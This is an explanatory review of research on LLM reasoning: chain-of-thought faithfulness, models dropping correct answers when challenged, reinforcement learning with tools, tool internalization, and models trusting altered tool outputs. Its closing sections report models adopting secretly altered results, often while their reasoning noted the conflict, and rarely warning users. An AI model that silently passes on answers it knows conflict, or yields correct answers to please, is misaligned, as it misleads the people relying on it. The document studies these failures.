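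As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately, without writing out its working. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its working was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered immediately. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Writing out the working therefore seems to have helped only on some tasks.

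The study also tested two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, the researchers first trained the model on worked solutions from o3-mini. With 64 solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and accuracy also improved. The second remedy added one of the two measures to the reward, which improved the working and kept accuracy about the same. Developers can train for correct answers and informative working together, but rewarding correct answers alone doesn't guarantee both.

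The earlier finding that many written steps in larger models hardly affect the answer comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. They slightly changed the numbers in one step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They ran this test twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed, because the model might otherwise recover the right number from an earlier step. A step's score is the average of the two changes in confidence. For example, if changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 98% to 97% in the first test and from 40% to 10% in the second, the changes are 0.01 and 0.30, and the score is 0.155.

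The steps with little effect were those that scored 0.005 or less, and in some of them a model appeared to check its own work. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from one model's working, its accuracy barely changed, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

Even meaningless text can help a model. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A model whose written steps are uninformative may still have worked out the answer in its internal computation, so none of this proves that it failed to reason.

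### Challenging a correct answer

A tester can also argue with a model and see whether its answer changes. Abbasloo (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, did this at Microsoft Research with 21 models and the same collection of grade-school problems as the DeepMind study. Each model answered a problem, a second copy of it argued for a contradictory answer, and the first copy had to reconcile the two.

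After the challenge, o3's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 93.6%, and GPT-5-chat's fell from 96.4% to 56.2%. Abbasloo takes large drops like GPT-5-chat's as a sign of fragile reasoning, but they could also happen because a model is too accommodating. Each problem has one right answer, so a model that tries to reconcile it with a wrong one may give it up even if its original derivation was sound. Some models also faced few real challenges. For example, o3-mini still got 91.6% right at the end, but the second copy had given a different answer on only 29.4% of the problems.

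The result is still useful to anyone who plans to use a model in a discussion. GPT-5-chat's 96.4% is weak evidence of how often it will be right after someone disagrees with it.

### Do newer models have the same faults?

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that some earlier critical findings by Apple researchers reflected a training quirk in obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Results in this field go out of date quickly. On Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 10.5% of the grids right, while the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5%. But newer models are not steadier in every respect. In Abbasloo's test, GPT-4 got 88.3% right after the challenge, while GPT-5 got 82.0%.

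*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 published puzzles similar to those in ConceptARC. Besides producing the usual grid, each model had to show command of the puzzle's rule in five other ways: writing a program that applied it, judging whether examples followed it, creating an example, repairing a faulty one and working backwards from an output to a possible input. The five models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%.

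Part of this drop is unavoidable, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A follow-up with GPT-5.4 gives better evidence. The model took ten more tests on each of 20 puzzles where it had passed all five, mostly with new examples of the same rule. It failed at least one retest on 15 of the 20 puzzles. Some failures may be random variation, and the main tests generally used low reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 is also older than the models Bubeck had in mind, so his claim could be true of those.

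If newer models are more often solvers, someone testing a newer model should start with a higher probability that it is a solver. If she puts that probability at 90%, the model's expected accuracy on new problems is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%, instead of 55%. She still can't tell from tests on old problems whether her model is an exception.

### When an outside source is more reliable

A tool can be safer than a model's own reasoning on new tasks, although the solver and finder example may suggest otherwise. A calculator multiplies unfamiliar numbers as reliably as familiar ones, while a model that does long multiplication in its written working may make a mistake. In the altered AIME problem, raising the program's limit so that it tries every base up to 10,000 is enough to get the correct sum, 4,604.

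The Santa Fe studies found similar advantages. When o3 received the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, it got 5.6% of the grids right without Python and 29.2% with it. The researchers think Python helped by giving o3 access to image-processing software. When o3 received the grids as numbers, Python made little difference.

Programs were also more consistent than the models that wrote them. In the follow-up to *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues ran GPT-5.4's programs on up to 10,000 more examples per puzzle, and no program changed from passing to failing or the reverse. Across all five models, when a model had written a correct program but failed another test of the same rule, its answer on that test agreed with its program only about 21% of the time. Running the program would often have been better than having the model apply the rule again.

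A program can still give wrong answers if the model writes the wrong rule into it. In tests on a much wider range of examples, only about 3% of the programs passed. This was a harsh test, since the original examples often gave no reason to expect the wider rule. But the limit of 1,000 in the AIME program causes the same kind of failure. The computer does every division correctly but prints the wrong total because the model set the limit too low.

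### What has to stay constant

Each route works on new tasks only while certain things stay the same:

| Route | What has to stay constant | A change that can cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | The method still applies, and the model can carry out every step | The problem needs a longer or unfamiliar chain of steps |
| Recalled | The question and its correct answer match the training data | Someone changes a number in the question |
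| Computed by a tool | The tool works as before, and the model gives it the right instructions | The answer lies outside the range that the program searches |
| Found | The source is available, accurate and covers the question | The problem is new and has no published solution |
| Obtained from another reasoner | The same person or model answers, and the question is within its ability | A company replaces the model that answers |

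A tester can also use the table to decide what to test. She can change the numbers in the questions if a model may have recalled its answers, or use unpublished problems if it may have found them online. She doesn't need to test for changes that will never happen. For example, a firm that will always have the same accurate database, and will only ask questions that the database covers, can safely rely on the finder's past results.

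## Whether reinforcement learning with tools builds a model's own competence

A company that relies on a model's tools needs to know what the model can do if a tool stops working. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning with tools, and scores usually rise. The higher scores could mean that a model has become better at the task itself, or only at using the tool.

### One training step with a tool

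DeepSeek's *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) scores each attempt against the rest of its group. *SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO works for a model that can call tools.

Suppose the training question is the altered AIME problem, which asks for the sum of the bases greater than 9 in which 17 divides 9997. The correct answer is 4,604, and the model can run Python programs. It makes eight attempts:

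- Two run a program that tries every base up to 10,000, and get 4,604.
- One works out that b + 7 must divide 2,702, asks Python for the divisors, and gets 4,604.
- One does everything in writing and gets 4,604.
- Two run a program that stops at base 1,000, and get 565.
- Two do everything in writing, make a mistake in the arithmetic, and get other wrong answers.

Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 4,604 and 0 if it isn't. The average reward in this group and the standard deviation are both 0.5. An attempt's score relative to its group is usually called its *advantage*, which here is +1 for the four right attempts and −1 for the four wrong ones.

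The training procedure then applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. For each token, it compares the probability under the adjusted weights with the probability when the model made the attempt. If ρ is the new probability divided by the old one and A is the advantage, the procedure adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · A)

Here "clip" means that a ratio below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and one above 1.28 counts as 1.28. Training makes tokens from right attempts more likely and tokens from wrong attempts less likely, but only by a limited amount at a time. For example, if a token in a right attempt had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12.8% brings no further benefit in that step.

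The update excludes the text that the tool returned, so the model reads this text but isn't trained to write it. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, note that Search-R1, which trains models to use a search engine, also excluded the retrieved text because this made training more stable. In the AIME example, the update excludes the number that Python prints but includes the "4,604" that the model writes in its final answer.

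### What the update reinforces

This procedure directly trains a model to decide when to call a tool, what input to give it and how to use the output. In the example, it makes a limit of 10,000 more likely and a limit of 1,000 less likely. It also trains the reasoning that the model writes around its calls, such as the step from 9997 to the divisors of 2,702, which the model could still use without Python.

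The model gets no such practice at the work the computer does. When it ran a program to test the bases, it never did the divisions itself, so rewarding those attempts doesn't teach it to divide. Only the attempts with written arithmetic can do that. If programs succeed more often than written arithmetic, training will lead the model to write more programs, and it will practise division even less. It may still get better at division, but only as a by-product of other changes to its weights.

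The reward also only roughly indicates which steps helped. If a correct attempt began with a pointless search, that search gets the same advantage of +1 as the step that solved the problem. In one of Zhou and colleagues' training runs, the average number of tool calls per attempt grew from 3.36 to 6.74. When the model had first learned from worked examples of tool use, the average stayed near 2.56.

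If every attempt in a group succeeds, the model learns nothing from the question, because every reward equals the average. This is true even if the attempts succeeded only because of Python and the model could never have solved the question alone. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed questions from their training data if all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed.

Adding a second reward can make the problem worse. Lin and Xu tried to get a model to run code earlier by adding a small bonus for early code and a small penalty for late code. Suppose all eight attempts are right, but four get a bonus of 0.01 and four get a penalty of 0.01. The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Four right answers are now penalized as heavily as the wrong answers were in the earlier example. This reward made training collapse in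 Lin and Xu's experiment.

They fixed the problem by calculating the advantage from correctness alone and then adding a limited adjustment for using code early. The model then made its first call about 1,000 tokens into its response instead of about 4,000, and its average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not measurably change. Training can therefore greatly change how a model uses a tool without making it better at the task.

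### Tool-free accuracy and the tool gap

To find out what training has improved, a tester can give the same model the same questions with and without its tools. *Tool-free accuracy* is how often the model is right without them. The *tool gap* is its accuracy with tools minus its tool-free accuracy. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, use these two quantities to split the effect of training:

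change in accuracy with tools = change in tool-free accuracy + change in tool gap

Suppose a model's accuracy with tools rises from 55% to 70% during training, and its tool-free accuracy rises from 50% to 62%:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with tools | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
| Tool-free accuracy | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Tool gap | 5 points | 8 points | +3 points |

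The model can now get 12 of the 15 extra points without any tool, and the other 3 come from a wider tool gap.

The gap between a model's accuracy with and without a tool can widen even if the tool doesn't solve more problems, because training can also reduce the mistakes that using the tool causes. For example, a model may zoom in on the wrong part of a picture and change a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose that before training, out of every 100 questions, the tool corrected 14 wrong answers and spoiled 9 right ones. If it corrects 12 and spoils 4 after training, the gap has widened from 5 points to 8.

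Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in two *vision-language models*, which take pictures as well as text. The models could use a tool that enlarges part of a picture. During training, the tool turned fewer and fewer right answers into wrong ones, but the number of wrong answers it corrected levelled off in one model and fell in the other. This was partly because the models got fewer questions wrong without the tool, which left fewer mistakes for it to correct.

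The models also remained weak at some of the skills that training reinforces directly. Ma and colleagues examined questions that one model failed without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed when it had the tool. In a sample of 100 cases where the model hadn't used the tool, they judged that it should have in 82. In another 99 cases, it had used the tool. It enlarged the wrong area in 52, and in 37 it enlarged the right area but still gave the wrong answer. In the remaining 10, the detail was too hard to make out even after enlargement.

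How a tester takes the tools away also affects the result. In Ma and colleagues' main test, the instructions did not mention the tool. When the instructions described the tool but the models were prevented from using it, accuracy was 5.8 points lower for one model and 13.0 points lower for the other. A tester who used this method would underestimate what the models can do alone and overestimate the tool gap.

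### Comparing with a model trained without tools

The 12 points in the example are the model's own in the sense that it no longer needs a tool to get them. But training with the tool may not have been the cause, because the model also practised on thousands of questions and might have improved just as much without any tool.

Suppose a model's tool-free accuracy rises from 50% to 62% after reinforcement learning with a tool. A fair comparison needs a control, a copy of the same starting model trained on the same questions for the same number of steps but without tools. If the control's tool-free accuracy rises to 61%, using the tool in training explains at most 1 of the 12 points. If the control reaches 66%, training with the tool has left the model 4 points less accurate on its own than training without it would have.

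Ma and colleagues ran this comparison by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not previously been trained with the enlarging tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The training set had about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution pictures, and the reward depended only on the final answer. They tested both models on six benchmarks at regular intervals during training.

Over training, changes in tool-free accuracy made up 70% of the total change for the first model and 78% for the second. These figures add up the sizes of all increases and decreases throughout training. The second model's tool gap narrowed because its tool-free accuracy grew faster than its accuracy with the tool.

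The controls, which were trained without the tool, improved just as much. When tested without tools, the first model ended at 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it, and the second ended at 68.1% and 67.8%. The average difference during training was less than 2 points for both models. Training with the tool did not seem to harm the models' own abilities, but it didn't improve them more than training without it did.

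The result is clear, but it covers only one simple tool and two fairly small models. The tool enlarges a picture, and the model still has to recognise what is there and answer the question. A tool that does more of the task could have a different effect.

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, make a stronger claim about mathematics. They trained text models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (weights) to solve problems with Python, using a reward that penalizes calls to Python on easier problems. They compared these models with others trained with Python but without that penalty.

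The 7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty for tool calls got 37.1% of attempts right on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.8% for the model trained without it, and made 28.2% fewer calls. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the penalty cut calls by 97.6%, from 0.83 per problem to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. When Fang and Sun blocked all calls, training with the penalty raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 4.8 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to do the reasoning itself.

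The GSM8K result shows that the model can solve those problems almost entirely without Python. But both models in the comparison had trained with Python, so the experiment can't show whether training without it would have worked as well. The advantage on the AIME is also small in absolute terms. The two 2024 exams have 30 problems between them, so 4.8 percentage points is about one and a half problems.

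The way Fang and Sun blocked the calls could explain part of the advantage. When a model tried to run code, it received a message that the code had not run and that it should continue reasoning. A model that habitually calls Python would get this message more often. Ma and colleagues' models did much worse when they had a description of a tool but could not use it, and something similar may have held back Fang and Sun's comparison model. Their method might still be useful where a tool sometimes fails, since failures would do less harm to a model that depends less on the tool.

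### Measuring internalization

*Internalization* means that a model no longer needs a tool for tasks it could previously do only with that tool. A rise in accuracy without the tool is too broad a measure of this, because it also includes everything the model would have learned anyway.

Cui and colleagues propose a narrower measure, the *internalization rate*. They start with questions that a model gets wrong alone but right when it sees the tool's output. They train one copy of the model with tools and another without, then test both without tools. The internalization rate is the share of these questions that only the copy trained with tools gets right.

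Cui and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one with tools and one without, from the same starting point and on the same data, and repeated each training run four times. The copy with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak score, 0.76 compared with 0.72, but its score then declined while the control kept improving. Its tool gap peaked at 6.4 percentage points at step 125 and later fell to 3.6. On questions where the model had the necessary information in its own view of the picture, the internalization rate peaked at about 0.19 near step 163 and then fell to 0.14. The researchers conclude that ordinary training with tools produces some internalization, but that it is limited and unstable.

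Even this may be too generous, because the measure counts differences in only one direction. Suppose the copy trained with tools solves 45 of 100 questions without tools, and the control solves 35. If both solve 26 of the same questions, the first copy solves 19 that the control misses, so the internalization rate is 0.19. But the control also solves 9 that the first copy misses, so the first copy's net advantage is only 10 questions.

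Luck alone can produce a positive rate. If two equally good models each solved a random quarter of the questions, the first would succeed where the second failed on about 19% of them (0.25 × 0.75). Real copies of one model tend to succeed on the same questions, so the true effect of chance is probably smaller. Still, the net difference between the two copies would be better evidence than the rate alone.

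### Whether the model has the information

Some tools process information the model already has, as a calculator does when the model has both numbers. Others supply new information, as a search engine often does. A vision-language model usually shrinks a large picture before processing it, so a tool that enlarges part of the original may reveal a street sign that was unreadable in the model's smaller copy.

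To separate the two cases, Cui and colleagues ran the tool on the shrunken copy instead of the original. If the tool's output still corrected the model's answer, the necessary information must have been in the copy, and the model had failed to use it. If not, the tool had probably relied on detail that the model never received.

The internalization rate reached 0.19 for questions where the information was in the copy, but stayed at about 0.02 where it wasn't. When the researchers gave the model higher-resolution copies for the second group of questions, it could internalize them almost as well as the first. Two models that lack the information will both get nearly everything wrong and have few chances to differ, so the 0.02 is a poor estimate of how much luck contributes to the 0.19. But the effect of higher resolution suggests that missing detail was what prevented internalization.

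Fang and Sun's experiment with a search engine fits this explanation. Their penalty for tool calls nearly eliminated the use of Python on GSM8K, but it only reduced the average number of searches from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. A model that never learned who won an election can't work it out the way it can work out a sum. Fang and Sun point out that they had to stop this training after 200 steps, when the model was still learning, so longer training might have reduced the searches further.

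### Training a model to replace its tools

Zhou and colleagues gave their model, Qwen3-VL-8B, tools that do much more than enlarge a picture. It could call specialist vision models that find objects, trace their outlines, estimate distances and determine which way objects face. They trained it in several ways and tested it on 516 multiple-choice questions that usually require several of these abilities. For example, to find the farthest teddy bear in a room, a model has to identify all the bears and compare their distances.

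| Training | Tool-free accuracy | Accuracy with tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 66.5% | 31.2 points |
| Final answers only | 52.7% | 52.1% | −0.6 points |
| Tool use only | 42.2% | 89.0% | 46.8 points |
| Reasoning without tools only | 71.1% | 62.6% | −8.5 points |
| Tool use and reasoning without tools | 72.7% | 91.3% | 18.6 points |

Training in tool use alone raised accuracy with tools by 22.5 points. Tool-free accuracy rose by only 6.9 points, and the tool gap widened by the other 15.6. In the crop-and-zoom study, by contrast, most of the change was in tool-free accuracy. The difference may be due to how much of the task the tools do. A model that receives the distance to each bear never has to judge distances itself, so it gets little practice.

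Training on final answers alone, without tools, raised tool-free accuracy by 17.4 points, more than twice the gain from training in tool use. Zhou and colleagues also report 52.7% for reinforcement learning without tools. The identical figures could be a coincidence or an error, so the exact size of this advantage is uncertain.

Tool-free accuracy rose most when the researchers trained for it explicitly. They used reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the tools, then collected about 42,000 of its successful attempts. A much larger model rewrote each attempt as ordinary reasoning that stated what the tools had found, such as the position and distance of each object. The smaller model then learned to write this reasoning and the answer from the picture alone. It also continued to train on the original attempts so that it would not forget how to use the tools. Without this training,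 its accuracy with tools fell below its accuracy without them.

Accuracy without tools rose by 28.8 to 44.5 points on MindCube and BOPASK, which also supplied training questions, but by only 6.5 to 12.7 points on MMSI and DA-2K, which did not. Much of what the model learned may therefore be specific to the kinds of questions it was trained on. On the main test without tools, the versions with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters scored somewhat higher (76.3% and 75.0%) than the version with 8 billion (72.7%).

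Cui and colleagues instead gradually withdrew tools that read text, converted charts into tables and located objects. At first, every tool call returned a result, but the chance of getting one fell to zero over 500 training steps. When a call returned nothing, the model had to predict the tool's output and continue from there. The researchers ran the real tool without showing the model the result, and rewarded the model for matching it. They also trained the model to continue its reasoning as it would have with the real output.

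This raised the internalization rate to 0.42, compared with 0.14 at the end of ordinary training with tools. That rate is also higher than luck could easily explain, since two equally good models with independent successes would average at most 0.25. Withdrawing the tools suddenly, at step 250, gave a rate of 0.27. Across 11 benchmarks, the fully trained model averaged 74.3 without tools, while the control averaged 70.8. Some models that still used tools did better on particular tasks. The best of them scored 88.2 on a test of reading text in pictures, compared with 81.2 for Cui and colleagues' model.

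Both methods train a model to write the output its tools would have returned, which the usual update leaves out. Discouraging a model from using its tools is not enough. When Cui and colleagues penalized tool calls instead of withdrawing the tools gradually, the internalization rate was only 0.13. This is a reason for caution about Fang and Sun's explanation of their results, although a penalty may work better in mathematics, where a text model can practise the missing steps in writing.

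### Solutions that a model cannot reach alone

Lin and Xu prove that a model with a tool can reach solutions that the same model could not realistically reach by writing text alone.

Their first proof uses a problem whose solution includes the output of a random function that only the tool can compute. The output is a string of m zeros and ones. A model without the tool can only guess it, and each guess has a probability of 2⁻ᵐ of being right. Therefore,

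P(solution without tool) = P(solution with tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

If the model finds the solution half the time with the tool and m is 20, it will find it without the tool about once in 2.1 million attempts. However small the probability below which a solution is out of reach in practice, a large enough m puts this solution out of reach without the tool but not with it. The model loses nothing by having the tool, because it can always choose not to use it.

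A random function is an extreme case because no amount of reasoning can predict it. A model could in principle carry out most useful calculations in writing, and Lin and Xu's second proof deals with these by limiting the number of tokens. A program that tests 10,000 bases is hardly longer than one that tests 100. But a model that tests them one at a time in writing, using 20 tokens for each, needs about 200,000 tokens for 10,000 bases. Lin and Xu's experiments allowed at most 16,384 tokens per response. A large enough version of such a problem will exceed any token limit.

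The second proof applies only to a method of solving a problem. Testing 10,000 bases in writing may be impractical, but a model that works out that b + 7 must divide 2,702 can find every valid base in a few lines. A tool extends what a model can solve only when there is no such shortcut or the model doesn't find it.

Lin and Xu tested Qwen3-8B with Python and with text only, allowing 256 attempts at each of 512 difficult competition problems. On 15.4% of the problems, the model succeeded at least once with Python but never with text only. The reverse was true for 1.8%. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the version with Python solved about 9 percentage points more. But this version had also been through reinforcement learning, and the text-only version apparently had not, so training may explain some of the difference.

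These results are compatible with the crop-and-zoom study because they concern the model and its tool together. Lin and Xu didn't test what the model could do without Python after training with it. If anything, their proofs limit what a model can internalize. Training can't teach a model to predict a random function, except by memorising particular outputs, and it can't fit a long calculation into a short response unless the model finds a quicker method.

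### When transfer is worth seeking

These five studies trained only models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with at most 35 billion parameters, and the evidence from matched controls comes entirely from vision tasks. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models, or for coding and research agents, whose tasks involve many more steps.

Within these limits, a model seems most likely to keep its gains when the tool is removed if it does most of the reasoning itself and the tool only assists. A developer who only wants tool-free accuracy may not need the tool in training, since the controls trained without it in the crop-and-zoom study did equally well. If the model will only sometimes have the tool, training with the tool makes more sense, because it also teaches the model to avoid the mistakes that tools can cause.

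Explicit training is worth considering when a tool does a large part of the task using information that the model already has. For example, a robot that normally sends its camera pictures to a specialist model to judge distances might lose its connection. Its developer could train the robot's own model to estimate those distances, then test it without the specialist on unfamiliar scenes. The robot should probably still use the specialist when it can, because the tools still added 18.6 points after the most successful training in Zhou and colleagues' study.

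For other tasks, there is little reason to want the model to work without tools. A bank's model can't deduce today's exchange rate, and a memorised rate would soon be out of date. It could write out thousands of multiplications, but a calculator is quicker and makes fewer mistakes. The bank would do better to train the model to choose the right figures and to report a failed calculation instead of guessing the result.

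## What tool use does to the reasoning left to the model

A model that uses a tool still has to choose the question, judge the result and connect it to the answer. The bank's model, for example, has to choose the right figures for its calculator, notice if the result is implausible and work out what it means for the customer. Several recent studies suggest that models often do this reasoning badly, sometimes even when the final answer is right.

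### A search in place of a proof

In one competition problem, the solver must find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The set from 1 to 6 qualifies, because 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5. Each set can be paired in 15 ways, and any of the three products could be the sum of the other two, so there are 45 equations to test per set.

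Gemini 2.5 Flash tried a few cases by algebra, then used a Python script to test every set up to a limit. The script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as its answer. The answer is correct, but as with the AIME program, the search can't rule out solutions beyond its limit.

A short argument can. Let n be the smallest number in the set. The product that stands alone is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The other four numbers are at least n, n + 1, n + 2 and n + 3, and pairing the smallest with the largest gives the lowest total, so their two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). A set can therefore qualify only if

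n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) ≤ (n + 4)(n + 5)

This simplifies to n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. A script that tests the six sets starting at 1 through 6 completes the proof. The computer does the same kind of work as before, but the bound justifies stopping at 6.

The example comes from *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), which calls this failure *tool-induced myopia*. By the paper's definition, the model uses the tool correctly and the code runs without error, but the output replaces reasoning that the problem requires. Using code for an exact calculation within a full derivation doesn't count.

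### Comparing solutions with and without Python

To measure how common this is, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems. When two of the researchers checked a small sample, they both agreed with 76% of its selections. Seven models attempted 1,000 of the problems with and without Python.

The researchers then examined the reasoning behind correct answers in three ways. GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions to a problem, scored both for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic, and chose the one with fewer errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution the model had left out. A smaller model, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps, judged whether each step was correct.

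| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python | Comparisons won by the solution without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
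| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

Python raised accuracy most for o4-mini, by 19.3 points. On average, GPT-5 more often picked the solutions written without Python, which also missed slightly fewer reference steps (46.2% against 48.8%). But it more often picked the solutions written with Python for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from the tool. The paper's claim that reasoning "consistently deteriorates" is therefore too strong. Its headline figure, that models without tools won up to 41.5% more often, is the ratio of GPT-4.1-mini's win rates without and with Python, 58.6% to 41.4%.

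With Python, models also made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more errors of logic, assumption and strategy, and fewer of their solutions were error-free. Part of this shift could arise because a model that solves more problems with Python probably has harder ones among its correct answers, and harder problems leave more room for logical errors. This objection applies less to the head-to-head comparisons, because both solutions address the same problem.

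The researchers also read the 70 solutions that their measures had marked as most suspect, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because of how these solutions were chosen, that figure doesn't show how common the problem is overall. In one, o4-mini had to find how many squares of a 7 × 7 board a chess king can visit without repeating any, if it can't move within a column. It correctly answered 43, but to rule out anything higher it only cited a "sharper" count that it never gave, and it mentioned a computer search for a suitable path. The missing proof is short. Every move takes the king between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered column. The even columns have only 21 squares, so the king can visit at most 22 in the odd ones, which makes 43 in total.

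### Could the judge have preferred longer solutions?

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues randomised the order of the two solutions shown to GPT-5, but they did not control for length. If solutions without Python contain more written derivation, a judge biased toward long answers would favour them.

Some AI judges favor long answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of responses in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting usually mattered more, and four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose.

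Soumik didn't test GPT-5, so its bias is unknown. The average gap in the Python study is less than 5 points (52.4% against 47.6%), and even a mild preference for length could produce it if the solutions without Python were usually longer. Counting missing steps doesn't remove the problem, because a longer solution has more chances to include a step from the reference. A better test would compare solutions of similar length, or ask mathematicians to grade them without knowing which used Python.

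The same doubt applies to the proposed remedy. The researchers first told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. With this prompt, the model beat the ordinary Python version in 52.7% of comparisons, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. They then trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same correct answer, raising the probability of the better-reasoned solution relative to the other. To create the worse solution, they had the model rewrite part of a good one so that it skipped steps and relied on the code's output.

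The trained model won 58.2% of its comparisons with the ordinary Python version and missed fewer reference steps. Its accuracy was 27.6%, a gain of only six problems in 1,000, and its score for individual steps fell slightly, from 85.9 to 83.3. Training may have taught the model to justify its answers better, or mainly to write out more of the derivation, which the judge in the comparisons might reward anyway.

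Newer models are much better at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports strong results on difficult proof contests, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models, though it may not have closed. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), models could use Python, specialist mathematical software and web search, and mathematicians graded their proofs. GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the research-level problems, but scored 75% on related questions that asked only for a final answer. Because the questions differed, the 26-point difference is only a rough estimate of how often it had the answer without the proof.

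### One step from the tool's output to the answer

Connecting a result to an answer can be much easier than proving a theorem, and some models still fail. Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, tested five models that take sound as well as text. In one task, a piece of music changes key, and the model has to say whether the new key is major or minor. The researchers varied how much of the answer a music-analysis report supplied:

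- When the report stated that the new key was major, all five models scored 100%.
- When it gave the new key as "D major", leaving one step, the three open models scored between 57% and 81%.
- When it gave only the chord leading into the new key, they scored between 0% and 26%.
- When it gave only the notes of that chord, they scored 0%.

The same three models were always right when asked directly whether D major is a major key, so the drop of up to 43 points at the first step happened because they often failed to apply that fact to the report. The later steps are harder to interpret, because some models also lacked the music theory they needed.

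The scoring makes the drop look larger than it would on single questions. The researchers tested the models on matched pairs, with one piece moving to a major key and the other to a minor key, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A score of 57% on pairs means between 57% and 78.5% of individual answers were right. A model that always answers "major" scores 0%. Most of the music was synthetic.

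Stronger models did better. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% with one step left. With only the chord, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 15%, while the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reasons before it answers, scored 86%. Writing out the missing step helped the open model Qwen2.5-Omni less. When it had to summarise the report and then answer from its summary alone, its score rose from 17% to 42% on one task but fell from 100% to 62% on another, because the summary left out something it needed.

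Rajesh and colleagues also gave the models reports with the wrong conclusion, and all five models followed the reports every time. This is partly excusable because the models could barely answer these questions from the sound alone. But on real guitar recordings, the open models identified the key on their own 50% to 62% of the time, and they still adopted a wrong key from the report in 33% to 100% of cases.

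### Accepting a wrong result

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 arithmetic problems, using a code tool whose output had been secretly altered. The main test multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and sometimes reversed its sign. On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and almost as often (33.5%) on problems they could solve without the tool. Individual models ranged from 4.9% to 60.4%.

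When two Qwen models answered with the altered number, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 64% to 73%. Across the code and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that used altered content included a warning to the user.

Newer models have a similar weakness with web search. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 search results containing plausible false answers, and each model adopted about half of them. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, the models adopted the false answers 33% to 40% of the time.

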